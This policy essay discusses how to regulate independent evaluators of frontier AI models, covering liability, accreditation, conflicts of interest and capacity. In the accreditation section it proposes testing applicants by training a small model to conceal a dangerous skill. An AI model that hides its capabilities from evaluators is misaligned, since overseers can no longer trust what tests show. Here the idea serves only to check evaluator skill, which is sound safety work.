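The EU later made unannounced visits compulsory for such certifiers. AI regulators could set comparable minimum steps from the start, such as confirming that the tested model is the one customers will use. An evaluator would be liable if it skipped a required step, but not if it took every step and still missed something. The liability could be capped at a fixed multiple of the evaluator's fee and covered by compulsory insurance. This liability would raise L in the inequality for evaluators that skip required steps, but no experiment or comparison has shown how large the effect would be.

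Evaluators also need protection from developers. A developer whose share price fell could sue an evaluator that published bad news in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support a legal safe harbour for evaluators that follow good practice, as long as either the developer or the auditor remains liable for any harm. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, goes much further and would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. An evaluator that rushed and ran too few tests might be careless without committing wilful misconduct, so the draft could remove liability where liability would be most useful.

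An evaluation can also help protect the developer from liability. Connecticut's pilot scheme, enacted in May 2026, lets companies that pass an evaluation use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Courts should therefore give a favourable report no more weight than its scope and assurance level justify.

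### How hard should it be to become an evaluator?

Nigeria licensed hundreds of firms quickly and later had to revoke 19 licences, while France approved a certificate that no firm was accredited to issue. These cases support a middle course between licensing evaluators too quickly and having none accredited, but the evidence is observational and comes from only two countries.

Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialties such as cybersecurity or biological risk. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise license an evaluator only for defined kinds of work, so a firm that can judge AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to test hacking abilities. They would also scale the paperwork to the firm's size.

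Accrediting people is hard in a field that has not agreed on its methods. An accreditor might fall back on checking degrees and written procedures without testing whether applicants can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic laboratories, where some tests are hidden among routine cases so that the analyst does not know which case is the test. For AI, a public body could train a small model to conceal a dangerous skill and see which applicants find it. This would test ability directly, but only on problems the public body knows how to create.

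New firms could receive provisional licences and face more frequent backchecks in their first two years. If a public body normally repeats one evaluation in five, it might repeat half of a newcomer's. This lets new firms enter the market before anyone knows how good they are, without leaving relying parties to find out which ones do poor work.

### Six qualified evaluators, two eligible

Suppose a developer needs an AAL-2 evaluation of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and six evaluators have the skills.

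| Evaluator | Link to the developer | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Advised it on safeguards last year | No |
| B | Is negotiating to sell it monitoring software | No |
| C | Gets most of its money from a donor who owns shares in it | No |
| D | Has a lead biologist who used to work there and still owns shares | No |
| E | None | Yes |
| F | None | Yes |

The administrator can choose at random between evaluators E and F, but the developer knows it will get one of them and can try to stay on good terms with both. If each is busy a third of the time, independently of the other, both will be free only about 44 per cent of the time, and neither will be free about 11 per cent of the time.

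Other safeguards have to rely on the same two firms. If E did the last evaluation and the rules require a change of evaluator, F gets the job without a draw. If another private evaluator must do the backcheck, E will check F's work this year and F may check E's the next, which gives each a reason to be lenient with the other.

The developer needs three eligible firms so that the previous evaluator can skip a round and still leave a random draw between two others. If two-thirds of qualified firms always have a conflict of interest, this specialty alone needs nine qualified firms.

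The administrator could relax some of the rules instead. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the developer but let other team members own them if they disclose it. D could then take part if someone without shares led the work. A could become eligible again after a fixed period without advising the developer. The case for excluding B is stronger, because B would be judging a company it is trying to sell to. C's conflict would remain until C found other donors.

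These changes give three eligible firms now and perhaps four later, but they don't bring in anyone with a different outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same social circles and have similar ideas about AI risk. A lottery among evaluators who think alike won't produce an independent view of which dangers should be tested for.

### Building capacity before making audits compulsory

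American states have begun to legislate for both the supply of evaluators and the demand for them. A law California passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn official designation but does not require developers to hire them. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits. Its law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers but does not name an authority to approve them. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department.

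Money need not be the main obstacle. If four developers each had two AAL-2 evaluations a year, at $1 million per evaluation, the total cost would be $8 million a year. Four contributions of $10 million, the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's estimate, would raise $40 million.

There may also be enough people in total at first. If each evaluation took two person-years, as Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI did, eight evaluations would take 16. Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier safety evaluation. But those people are not interchangeable, and the six-evaluator example shows that conflicts can quickly leave a specialty with no eligible evaluators. Continuous AAL-3 audits would need far more staff, as would a law that covered every business using AI for important decisions.

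A levy could therefore start before the audits and pay for training, blind proficiency tests and the public body's own testers. Kalkar and colleagues reserve part of their fund for shared methods and new entrants. Brundage and colleagues see university researchers as a promising source of staff, since many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies help new evaluators get access to developers, who may otherwise deal only with the few evaluators they already know.

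Lawmakers could then make AAL-1 evaluations compulsory for the largest developers and require AAL-2 in each specialty once every developer has at least three eligible evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want public reports on the market's capacity at least every quarter, which would supply the number of eligible evaluators. Nigeria's weak audits and France's lack of certifiers support this sequence, but neither case shows that three is the right number.

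The drawback of waiting is that developers will keep releasing models while evaluators are training. Developers might also prolong the wait on purpose, for example by hiring away the best evaluators. A fixed deadline would limit both problems. If too few private evaluators were eligible by then, the public body could do the evaluations itself. The EU's code of practice instead excuses a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified, which gives developers little reason to want more evaluators.
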